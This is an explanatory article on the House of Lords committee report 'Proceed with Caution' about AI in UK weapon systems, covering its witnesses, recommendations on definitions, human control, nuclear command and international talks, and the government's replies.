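# The House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems and Its Report "Proceed with Caution"

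## The committee, its members and the evidence it heard

The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee was a temporary committee of the upper house of the United Kingdom's Parliament. The House appointed it on 31 January 2023, with Lord Lisvane as chair. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, covers how the UK should develop, use and regulate weapons that rely on artificial intelligence. The report's main subject is the autonomous weapon system (AWS), a weapon that can carry out some or all of the steps of finding, selecting and attacking a target without further human action. During the inquiry, Lisvane said in PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare* that such a weapon is attractive because it may carry through an attack when a human pilot would not. He also worried that if the weapon then does something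 that amounts to a war crime, a court may struggle to find anyone to hold responsible.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs these weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. States wrote most of it with human decision-makers in mind, and governments still disagree about whether AWS require a new treaty.

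### How the committee came about

Since 2012 the Lords has usually set up about four special inquiry committees a year. Each studies one subject, reports and dissolves. Members propose the subjects, and the Liaison Committee recommends which to take up. It looks for topics that draw on members' experience, complement the work of House of Commons committees, cut across government departments and fit into a year. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022), the committee received 20 proposals for 2023 and recommended AI in weapon systems, primary care, secondary education and horticulture. The House agreed on 15 December 2022 in a short exchange, which is available in full on Parallel Parliament (2022), a website that reprints the official record of debates.

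A committee of this kind can take evidence in public, question ministers and publish recommendations, but it cannot make a government adopt them. Ministers normally reply within two months. By then the committee no longer exists and cannot press them, although the Liaison Committee sometimes follows up on an old report.

The inquiry grew out of a 2018 report by a Lords committee under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, which examined AI in general and touched on weapons only briefly. Lord Browne of Ladyton recalled in May 2022, in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022), that the 2018 committee had lacked the capacity to go further and had said the subject deserved its own inquiry. Clement-Jones then proposed one, calling it "unfinished business".

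Clement-Jones's text, reproduced in full in Drone Wars UK's *New trials of AI-controlled drones show push towards ‘killer robots’* (2023), leaned towards restraint. It listed the governments, technology executives and campaign groups that wanted a treaty, and asked whether international limits would stifle innovation, as the government claimed. The House of Lords Liaison Committee suggested a more neutral scope, covering benefits as well as risks and balancing innovation with safeguards. Campaigners were still pleased. UNA-UK, a charity that coordinates the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, noted that no committee of either House had focused on military AI before.

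### The policy the committee examined

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, announcing that it would use AI everywhere from the back office to the battlefield. An accompanying policy statement, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", contains five ethical principles for military AI. The MOD promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in any AI weapon able to identify and attack targets, and repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign and others objected that the MOD had not explained how it would decide what was appropriate.

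The strategy also contains a scale of autonomy with five steps, which the committee reprinted in its own summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023):

1. **Human operated:** a person controls the system.
2. **Operator assistance:** the system helps the person who operates it.
3. **Task autonomy:** the operator starts a pre-set task and the system completes it alone.
4. **Conditional autonomy:** the operator chooses an action, and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions.
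5. **Highly autonomous:** the system makes its own decisions within goals that people have set.

The scale is useful for describing a machine, but it does not define a point beyond which a weapon becomes unacceptable. A missile defence gun on a warship and a drone that hunts individuals through a city could both rank near the top.

### Members and advisers

The committee had 13 members, several of whom had held senior posts in the Ministry of Defence. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), was a retired general who had headed the armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff. Browne, for Labour, had been Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative, had been a defence minister under Margaret Thatcher. Lisvane, also a crossbencher, was a former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official, and had been clerk to the Commons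 Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s.

The other Conservatives were Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, Lord Fairfax of Cameron and Lord Sarfraz, a venture capitalist who sat on the advisory board of the software company C3.ai. Clement-Jones and Baroness Doocey were Liberal Democrats, and Lord Grocott sat for Labour. The Bishop of Coventry brought the Church of England's interest in the ethics of war.

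The membership changed during the year. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a Labour peer with ties to the Royal Navy, left because her front-bench work took up too much of her time. Lord Mitchell, a Labour peer with a background in information technology, and Lord Triesman, a former general secretary of the Labour Party, had joined by 25 May. The bishop chaired that day's session in Lisvane's absence. He left on 6 November, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry*, so he was no longer a member when the report came out.

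Professor Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge were the committee's specialist advisers on technical matters. Calder also gave evidence as a witness on 25 May 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Cathy Adams, a member of the committee's staff, guided members through international humanitarian law.

In the Lords debate on the report on 19 April 2024, Houghton declared advisory roles with Thales, Tadaweb and Whitespace, and said that all three companies had some interest in exploiting AI for defence (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

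### Who gave evidence

The committee issued a public call for evidence on 6 March 2023, as Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* reported. It heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Members also visited research establishments in Cambridge and Scotland, and the military's Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, outside London.

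The witnesses included international lawyers, AI researchers, retired officers and officials, and people from industry. Among them were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had given a BBC Reith Lecture on autonomous weapons, and the Oxford academic Mariarosaria Taddeo. Much military AI does not itself fire weapons, and the UK Parliament transcript shows that the researcher Yasmin Afina urged members to look beyond weapons to the software that armed forces use for strategic decisions and for finding targets.

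The engineers and campaigners among the witnesses overlapped. At the session of 29 June, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the software engineer Laura Nolan appeared with Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, and Taniel Yusef, listed as a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2023), the record of an earlier hearing by a parliamentary group that Clement-Jones co-chaired, identifies Yusef as the technology developers' coordinator of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Another engineering witness was Jurriaan van Diggelen, who led Dutch research on human-machine teams.

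The MOD gave evidence last. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, appeared on 7 September with Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes and the senior official Paul Lincoln. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day runs to question 190.

### The session of 20 April 2023

Four witnesses from strategy and industry gave evidence to the committee one morning in April 2023. *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, 2023) covers most of the arguments that the members later had to weigh. Courtney Bowman ran privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Kenneth Payne was professor of strategy at King's College London, and James Black worked on defence at the research institute RAND Europe. Keith Dear, who had been an intelligence officer for 18 years, worked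 at the technology company Fujitsu but spoke in a personal capacity.

Dear made the boldest case for delegating authority to machines. He proposed to measure how often people make mistakes in a given combat scenario and then test a machine in the same one. If the machine produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, he argued, it would be unethical not to delegate authority to it, and a bereaved parent might one day sue the ministry for withholding it. He saw no need for new law. He thought a commander who delegates to a machine should check its training data and its limits, much as they would check a subordinate's training.

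Payne's objection is a problem for that test. He pointed out that IHL combines two conflicting moral ideas: everyone has a right to life, and commanders must sometimes weigh one number of deaths against another. People fudge this conflict, but a programmer would have to settle it. If Payne is right, Dear's error rates would work well for telling a missile from an airliner but much less well for judging an attack near civilians, because people who disagree about how many deaths the attack could justify will also disagree about what counts as an error.

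Bowman's views were closer to Payne's than his employer's business might suggest. He thought machines were good at quantitative assessments of a battlefield but incapable, now or in the foreseeable future, of the value judgements the law requires, so he wanted operators trained well enough to know when to step in. Black thought the setting mattered most, because a ship that shoots at an incoming missile raises few of the problems of a weapon that must read faces in a crowded city. He added that officers reach senior posts by flying aircraft or leading troops, and may understand little of the AI they authorise.

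Discussing the danger of accidental escalation, Payne described a war game run by RAND in the United States in which both sides used teams of humans and machines. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to automatic decision-making, so each had reason to strike first, and the crisis escalated quickly. Dear expected other machines to slow such escalation, as they already do in financial markets, where automatic delays interrupt runaway trading. But he conceded that nobody could impose a delay on both sides in a war the way a regulator can on every trader.

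The panel had little faith in arms control. Payne said that experts cannot agree on what counts as AI, that its development leaves far fewer physical traces than uranium enrichment, and that states have a strong incentive to cheat. He was uncomfortable with this conclusion. Black hoped that the UK could broker between the United States and China, provided it had enough capability of its own to be credible.

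Dear also told the committee that a friend had asked him to name one major AI project that had significantly changed how British forces fight, at scale, and he could not think of any. So by April the committee had already heard from an enthusiast about the gap between the ministry's talk and its practice, which it later criticised.

### Complaints about the committee and its witnesses

Drone Wars UK, which monitors military drones and belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained that the members all came from the country's political and military establishment and were never likely to oppose new weapons. It added that some seemed to struggle with the technology. Houghton, by contrast, told the Lords in an April 2024 debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, that many expert witnesses had been too negative. He called some "technical doom-mongers" and said others seemed to make a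 living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical puzzle. Hamilton said he did not understand why the committee had heard so many people from Stop Killer Robots.

Drone Wars UK has a point about the membership, though the Lords had intended much of the committee's makeup. Clement-Jones had argued for the inquiry partly by pointing to the former commanders and ministers who could sit on it. The remark about technology also has some support, since Grocott told the April panel that he did not yet have the systems clear in his own mind. The transcripts give less support to Houghton's complaint. None of the four witnesses on 20 April opposed autonomous weapons outright, and when discussion turned to a pause in AI research, Lisvane remarked that members had been "generally quite sceptical" of an earlier witness's plea for "slow AI". The committee did hear critics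 of the technology, but they did not persuade it to recommend a general ban. Hamilton, who had feared a Luddite report, was relieved by the one he signed. Drone Wars UK also liked parts of it, and expected the members' standing to make their recommendations harder for ministers to sidestep.

### The verdict and the government's reply

The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* counts 36 conclusions and recommendations in the committee's report. The committee accepted the ministry's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but concluded that aspiration "has not lived up to reality". In the debate, Lisvane softened this criticism to "not entirely lived up to reality", but he still insisted that ministers must embed ethical and legal principles at every stage of design, development and deployment.

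Lisvane named four priorities in that speech. He said the government should lead by example in international work to regulate AWS, adopt the operational definition of them that the UK lacks, ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and make its procurement fit for buying AI. UK Parliament's version of the committee's summary lists four slightly different priorities. It omits procurement and includes a separate call for an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which states detect a nuclear attack and transmit orders to use nuclear weapons. Lisvane had included that ban under international leadership.

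The UK Government replied on 21 February 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024), nearly three weeks after the customary two-month period ended. It said that "proceed with caution" mirrored the approach it was already taking. In a speech in April, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, called the phrase "very wise advice" but turned down both the definition and the swift international agreement that the committee had asked for.

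## Defining autonomous weapons and agreeing international rules

The government refused to define autonomous weapons mainly because it feared that other states would use the definition as the basis for a treaty ban. The dispute over the definition was therefore also about international law, and it began before Lisvane's committee was set up.

### The definitions of 2018 and 2023

In 2018 the MOD did have a definition, which, Airforce Technology reported, reserved the term for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The MOD classed a weapon that followed programmed rules to a predictable outcome as automated. The Lords committee that studied AI that year found that definitions varied widely between countries, and criticised the British one as out of step. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, objected to a test that required a weapon to be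 "aware and show intention". No weapon of the time could meet that test, so the UK could promise never to own an autonomous weapon without giving anything up.

By 2023 the Ministry of Defence had no official definition of autonomous weapons. It told Lisvane's committee in written evidence, quoted in UK Parliament's summary, that such terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". It added that a narrow definition would quickly become outdated and could hinder international talks.

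The committee concluded that the lack of a definition made it harder for the UK to form policy and take a full part in talks on international rules (item 4). It saw no good reason why the UK could not adopt a flexible definition, as other states had done. It proposed its own wording (item 5), which the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reprints. Under this wording, a fully autonomous system, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and does so "without further intervention by an operator". A partially autonomous system can, to a greater or lesser degree, make its own decisions in "critical functions", which include identifying a target, classifying it, intercepting it and attacking it.

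The committee's definition of full autonomy is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Palantir recommended the US definition in its written submission, but admitted that it leaves out semi-autonomous weapons, which can raise many of the same problems. The committee's category of partial autonomy includes these weapons but is very broad. Software that labels vehicles for a gunner has some autonomy in identification, so a large part of a modern arsenal might count.

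In the Lords debate of April 2024, Browne reminded ministers of what two witnesses had said about the problems caused by having no definition (Hansard, 2024). Stuart Russell had told the committee that the lack of specificity was creating damaging ambiguity in cooperation between governments. Mariarosaria Taddeo worried that while the term stayed vague, an unscrupulous state could develop autonomous weapons and never call them that. She wanted a technically sound definition that states could agree on before they discussed rules.

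Some witnesses were less concerned about precise definitions. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons at the University of Buckingham, had some sympathy with the view that nobody should worry too much about them. Grocott, however, said that states making an agreement need to know what they are talking about.

### Phalanx and the claim to have no fully autonomous weapons

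In the debate, Lord Hamilton raised a useful test case, the Phalanx gun, which defends most of the Royal Navy's major ships at close range. A crew can operate it manually or let it identify incoming targets and open fire by itself. Hamilton said he would be surprised if ships in the Red Sea were not using the automatic mode against Houthi missiles.

The committee did not rule on Phalanx, but the wording of its definition implies that Phalanx is a fully autonomous weapon. Once a sailor activates it, the system can identify an incoming object as a threat, select it and fire without further human intervention. The only doubt is over the words "with lethal force". If they mean force capable of killing, a rapid-firing gun plainly qualifies. If they mean force used against people, shooting down a missile would not count, but shooting down an aircraft with a pilot aboard would. Because the definition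 covers what a system can do, the ability to shoot down such an aircraft may be enough.

This creates a difficulty for Minto, who in the same debate repeated the ministry's assurance that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons. Under the proposed definition, he would have had to withdraw that assurance or make an exception for defensive guns. He could have answered that officers decide when to switch Phalanx on and can switch it off again, but the definition's words "once activated" already allow for that. His assurance therefore depends on a narrower meaning of "fully autonomous" that the ministry has not published. Clement-Jones argued in the debate that the lack of a definition allows the government to make the claim.

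None of this makes Phalanx unlawful or unwise. Hamilton recalled that when members asked the Stop Killer Robots witnesses about it, they said their concerns did not apply to it. The committee's transcript of 8 June 2023 contains two versions of that answer. Sharkey did not count Phalanx as an autonomous weapon and placed it among weapons that "sense and react to military objects". Richard Moyes, who coordinates Stop Killer Robots, counted missile defences as autonomous weapons because their sensors determine exactly when and where force falls, but he thought their users controlled them well enough, and he would not ban them.

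Moyes's answer is more useful because it separates the definition from a later rule on which weapons are acceptable, so the definition can be broad and simple. Sharkey's approach requires deciding where to draw the line for each machine. He described MANTIS, a German gun that shoots down mortar shells and, according to its manufacturer, can also locate where they were fired from. If it automatically fired back at that spot, he said, it would become an autonomous weapon because it would not check whether the mortar was in the middle of a village.

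### The government's case against a definition

The UK Government refused to adopt a definition, arguing first that IHL already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee, so a definition would give nobody new protection. It also argued that a definition could do harm, because ministers saw a strong tendency in international debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning types of weapon. They accepted that the committee did not intend this, but called it a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", with Russia fighting in Ukraine.

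The government also objected to the definition's wording, which describes what a machine could do at one moment in its life and ignores the controls that people apply before, during and after. For example, the navy might have a drone whose software could choose its own targets, but disable that function so that a person approves every shot. A ban based on the definition could still prohibit the drone because the software has that capability, which the government called "an unacceptable constraint".

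Both objections reflected suspicion of other states. The government wrote that the UK and its partners oppose autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but that potential adversaries have made no such commitment. It expected these adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while building unsafe weapons of their own. Minto went furthest in the debate, saying that the swift international agreement the committee wanted "would be a gift to our adversaries".

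Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, also did not mind leaving the term undefined, because a definition might exclude unanticipated developments. Browne's answer was that the committee would have been content with a provisional definition that changed with the technology, which would at least have shown what ministers currently thought. He compared regulating an undefined weapon to making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". Lisvane believed that a definition would give the UK more influence abroad. Clement-Jones asked ministers to explain how new international law would threaten British defence, and Minto, short of time, promised to write to him.

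The government's best objection is the one about potential, because a definition based on capability does cover weapons that almost everyone accepts, such as Phalanx. A treaty could avoid the problem by restricting how states use a weapon, though other states would then have to trust that disabled software stays disabled. The fear that a definition leads to a ban is less convincing, because a government can define a weapon and still refuse a treaty about it. The United States has an official definition nearly the same as the committee's, and it was still resisting a binding treaty in November 2026.

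### Whether existing law is enough

The committee asked for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons (item 25). States would agree criteria for whether such a weapon is compatible with IHL, with human moral agency at the centre, and would prohibit systems that do not meet them. The committee's summary allowed that the result could be non-binding measures that clarify how the law applies, rather than a treaty.

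Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE is open to all parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a text.

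The UK was an active member of the GGE. In March 2023 it co-sponsored "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems", which would prevent weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully and would set out measures to ensure accountability. In May it joined 51 other states in a similar statement on unlawful weapons and human responsibility. It also proposed that the GGE write an authoritative account of how IHL applies and of agreed good practice. In November it joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group, to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and supported the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. These proposals fit the government's view that IHL is "technology-agnostic", meaning that it applies to the effects of an attack whatever machine carries it out, and that states therefore need to apply it better rather than add to it.

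The government's argument works for some weapons, such as a system that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, which is already unlawful. Moyes was worried about weapons that existing law might allow. He described sentry guns on the Korean border that could target people automatically, although their users had not set them to do so, and said he would ban that mode even if North Korea built the same gun. He saw something dehumanising in machines that process people for death. IHL has no rule against that as such, so only a new rule could forbid it. He added that whether a person is a lawful target depends on the situation, and that carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a lawful target.

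Attlee accepted that people should keep control where they can. He imagined an enemy armoured unit that has parked its vehicles in the open while its soldiers sit around campfires some distance away. A competent officer who had read the intelligence would see that the unit had given up, but a drone might not. Attlee also raised the strongest objection to new rules. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and he said that, "absent any relevant treaty", a country fighting for its survival would have to use drones that can carry on without the link. His wording leaves room for a treaty, though he expected one to be very hard to negotiate.

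Several peers doubted that a text would bind the countries that matter. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, pointed to the convention on cluster munitions, which the UK joined but some serious military powers, including an ally, did not. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, also a crossbencher, preferred the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that more than 50 countries had endorsed, including the UK, the United States and France. Russia and China had not endorsed it, which weakens the case for preferring a non-binding text as a way to win over the countries that matter.

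### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In the April 2024 debate, Labour's spokeswoman, Baroness Anderson, said that the lack of an agreed definition must make conversations with partners harder, and suggested an agreed framework if ministers could not accept a definition. Labour came to power that July but has not adopted a definition, and it has stayed close to the previous government's position on a treaty.

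The GGE's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had finished its work on 4 September 2026, adopting its final report by consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text. The final report was weaker than those states had hoped. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, called it heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

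The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. In a statement on 22 October, an Ireland-led coalition of 50 states had called for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 leading to a draft protocol. The UK did not back the statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting.

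A clear majority at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

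States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could instead focus on what was missing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

The UK's part is less clear than Russia's. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the *Guardian*, lists the UK among countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The same list includes France and Germany, which had signed the Irish-led call for a mandate a month earlier, so it may blur differences between governments. The UK did not sign that call, which is firmer evidence of its position and consistent with what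 ministers had told the Lords in 2024. The committee had hoped the UK would lead at this point, but it was more reluctant than France and Germany, two of its closest European allies.

Russia's conduct that week did not fit Minto's description of a treaty as a "gift to our adversaries". If a treaty would restrain Britain while Russia cheated, Russia had good reason to want one, yet it spent the five days preventing negotiations. China said it was willing to accept a new protocol, so Minto's suspicion may still apply there. Hamilton had told the Lords he was certain nothing would happen on this front, and so far he has been about right. The government had called the GGE the most appropriate forum for these issues, but Russia has a veto there, so the group was never likely to produce the swift agreement the committee wanted.

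### Armed groups and the Bletchley Declaration

The committee also worried about armed groups, which a treaty between states would not bind. It warned (item 16) that they could build autonomous weapons from commercial drones and freely available AI software. It asked the government (item 17) to limit the spread of the components and to show Parliament that it could protect the public through "deterrence by denial", which means making attacks so likely to fail that nobody tries them.

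The government pointed to export controls and to the Home Office's Counter-Drones Unit, which helps police forces detect, track and identify drones. It did not explain how these defences would work against a drone that chooses its own target. This matters because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to stop with the jamming Attlee described.

The committee also commended the Bletchley Declaration (item 3), a statement on AI safety that 28 countries had agreed at a summit in England a month before the report came out. It urged the government to apply the declaration's principles to defence, which the summit had left out. Ministers thought the principles already matched the MOD's own, and said they would consider applying them more explicitly when they updated their AI policy.

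### AI in nuclear command

The committee accepted that AI could strengthen deterrence with conventional weapons, but said the government must not use autonomous weapons in a way that might escalate a conflict unintentionally (item 18). A witness in a UK Parliament transcript said this could happen if a state under attack misreads who did what, because actions by AI systems can be hard to attribute and faster analysis leaves leaders less time to find out.

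The same mistakes could be catastrophic with nuclear weapons. The committee feared that AI in nuclear command, control and communications would spur arms races and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. An enemy might hack the system or poison its training data, and officials might mistake its statistical correlations for facts. The committee acknowledged some benefits, which Lisvane listed in the debate as better early warning, easier cross-checking of intelligence and stronger protection against cyberattack. The committee still wanted the UK to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in these systems (item 19).

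The government made a narrower promise to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. The committee's ban would stop a navy from using machine learning to decide whether a radar trace is a missile, but the government's promise would allow it as long as a politician makes the final decision. A prime minister with only a few minutes to respond to a mistaken warning would have little control over that decision. Lisvane complained that ministers would not commit to removing AI entirely.

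However, a ban might remove something useful. Erroll recalled that faulty sensors once suggested an attack on the United States, and a person noticed that something looked wrong. He said an AI system might have spotted the error sooner, or it might have done the opposite. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to inspect, a problem Payne had raised about arms control for AI in general. A more practical rule might keep AI out of warning and launch decisions but allow it to guard the networks against intrusion, though neither side proposed this.

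The new Labour government was no more open than its predecessor. In February 2025, the defence minister Lord Coaker was asked what work was under way on AI in nuclear command. He replied in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that the government does not discuss the details of how it commands them.

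## Keeping weapons under human control

Ministers would not take AI out of nuclear command, but they promised that people would stay in control of nuclear weapons. The committee wanted a similar promise for every AI-enabled AWS that the UK deploys (item 24). It asked for "meaningful human control", meaning that people understand a weapon and influence its use enough to direct it and answer for what it does. Its reason was mainly legal and similar to Lisvane's worry that a court might find nobody to hold responsible. The committee concluded that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" (item 23). According to Hansard, Houghton said in the Lords debate that the need to keep human agency pre-eminent was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

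The UK Government entirely agreed that people remain accountable, and wrote that the MOD already assigns responsibility through the chain of command, rules of engagement and safety duties. Deciding what the accountable person must know and be able to do is harder. The committee set no minimum and admitted that this is difficult to define (item 10), because it depends on how complex and transparent the system is, on the operator's training, and on where and for how long the weapon operates. It asked for control at every stage of a system's life, above all when a system selects and attacks targets (item 11), and wanted the government to show that there would be enough control to comply with IHL (item 21).

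In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's transcript of 25 May 2023, Hamilton wondered whether human control of autonomous weapons was a contradiction in terms, since by nature nobody controls an autonomous weapon. Calder replied that autonomy comes in degrees. A person "in the loop" can start or stop each action, while a person "on the loop" oversees the system as a whole but not each event.

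### Whether a machine can judge an attack

On 29 June Browne asked whether an algorithm could technically judge proportionality, weighing civilian harm against military gain as international humanitarian law requires. Nolan said it could not, according to the transcript of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, because the value of an attack depends on the wider campaign and a weapon in the field has only the images in front of it. Her argument is more about information than intelligence, so a more intelligent model would not by itself solve the problem. A headquarters could give the weapon an estimate of the target's value before launch, but a person would have made that estimate, and it would go out of date as the battle changed.

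Yusef explained how a weapon can fail at the earlier step of recognising a target. A simple classifier turns an image into numbers and sorts them into classes on either side of a mathematical boundary. People choose the data, the labels and the thresholds, and a small change in the boundary can make the system fail to detect a child. In her example, the classifier labelled a cat as a dog. Lord Sarfraz said he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat, and Yusef replied, "I assume you did not shoot it." She feared that after a bad strike, witnesses would say that civilians had died, while the weapon's records would show a correct calculation that the target was a military base. The models available in 2026 are far more capable than her classifier, but investigators could still give too much weight to a record that shows high confidence.

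Enemark objected on principle, arguing that only people can exercise discrimination and proportionality and that the idea of a machine doing so is "philosophical nonsense, arguably". Houghton answered that others believe a silicon chip can do anything a person can, and that forces should proceed cautiously until someone proves it, which Enemark said nobody could do.

Their positions were closer than the exchange suggested. Houghton proposed fielding only weapons whose behaviour people can understand and forecast, and keeping all of them under meaningful human control. He also accepted that the commander who authorises a machine stays legally responsible for it. Enemark sees IHL as a way to make people take responsibility for force, so he thinks Dear's test of comparing error rates misses the point. That is a good reason to insist on a responsible person, but it does not show that this person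 must approve every shot.

Van Diggelen proposed "prior control", which would keep a weapon under human control without a person approving each shot. The commander thinks through what might happen and gives the machine instructions for each case, and the machine then acts alone within those instructions. He would forbid it to make moral decisions, by which he meant unplanned decisions that affect human values and may have legal consequences. But Nolan said that a commander cannot reliably anticipate the damage if the weapon chooses the exact time, place and target, because the number of possible outcomes grows very quickly as systems interact. Prior control is therefore most credible for a short mission in a small area against a distinctive kind of target.

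### Automation bias

People who can overrule a machine often fail to do so. Nolan, a software engineer for more than two decades, told the committee that she had introduced a bug into her code the week before by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT. This is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. She said that nobody knows how to eliminate it, and that people are especially poor at supervising a machine that is usually right, because the job is boring. Keeping them actively involved works better.

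Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, thought it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that react in under a second. Van Diggelen was more hopeful, saying that designers could make a system signal when it is uncertain or meets something unlike its training data, so that operators gradually learn when to step in.

Later wars have given the committee's worry more weight. Baroness Hodgson told the Lords that users of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, reportedly spent 20 seconds considering each target. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* relays a Bloomberg report that some staff at the American command responsible for the Minab strike relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. That does not prove that this reliance caused the strike. Palantir has since added a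 feature that rechecks the intelligence for signs that human reviewers missed. This may catch mistakes, but it also gives hurried reviewers another automated system to rely on.

### Safeguards through a weapon's life

The committee's first safeguard was better training data (items 6 and 7). In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's transcript of 7 September 2023, Copinger-Symes explained that if most pictures of an enemy tank show it against dark green European countryside, a model may fail to recognise it in a desert. The MOD can add synthetic pictures with other backgrounds, but Browne pointed out that the people and models that make them have biases too, and Copinger-Symes agreed that nobody could eliminate bias completely. Lincoln added that the MOD might also need data on civilian vehicles, so that a system learns to distinguish them from military ones.

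The committee wanted more resources for data, data-sharing agreements with allies, and continuous audit and independent certification where appropriate. The government said it was pursuing data-sharing with allies and would keep ownership of its data. It would also "examine options" for making suppliers disclose their models, data and training methods. It did not commit to independent certification. Nolan had told the committee that the big auditing firms do not audit datasets because nobody pays them to, and that they probably lack the skills.

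The committee accepted that it may be impossible to test a weapon against every situation, but it wanted standards for data, human-machine interaction, transparency and resilience (items 8 and 9). Nolan described a training flight on which a pilot selected a dummy missile. A simple automatic system detected that the firing tube was blocked and switched to another, so the pilot fired a live missile. The system had worked as designed, but it could not detect that this was an exercise. A test of the system alone could easily have missed the danger. Ramchurn said that existing test frameworks do not suit AI that works alongside people, and blamed human error for crashes of the Army's Watchkeeper drones.

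The government agreed to test whole teams of people and machines, and to retest when the setting changes. It promised to review its existing standards and update them "as necessary". Lisvane complained in the debate that the government had given no detail about how it would create the new standards.

The committee also asked the government to compare AWS with human-operated weapons, including the mistakes people make (item 14), because it thought better accuracy might reduce casualties (item 13). Copinger-Symes said the MOD already made such comparisons, for example between a recognition system and ten image analysts. Most of the MOD's own targeting systems were still in research, but it had used commercial tools during the evacuation from Sudan to find safe places and gatherings of civilians. The government replied that its priority was to get the best from people and machines working together,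 and that it would also measure workload and training needs.

That is reasonable for an armed force that plans to use the two together, but it leaves open whether the combination harms fewer civilians than people do alone. To find out, the MOD would need good records of the harm its existing weapons cause. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

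On resilience to attack (item 15), the committee warned of a "sole-ownership fallacy" of planning as if the enemy had no AWS of its own. Ramchurn said that if an enemy tampered with its training data, a system might mistake a child with a toy gun for a terrorist. Van Diggelen wanted developers to check all data themselves and not let a weapon learn from whatever it encounters in the field. Even then, he said, an enemy could fool it with strange camouflage. The government wrote that "significant work" was under way on threats and countermeasures, but gave few specifics.

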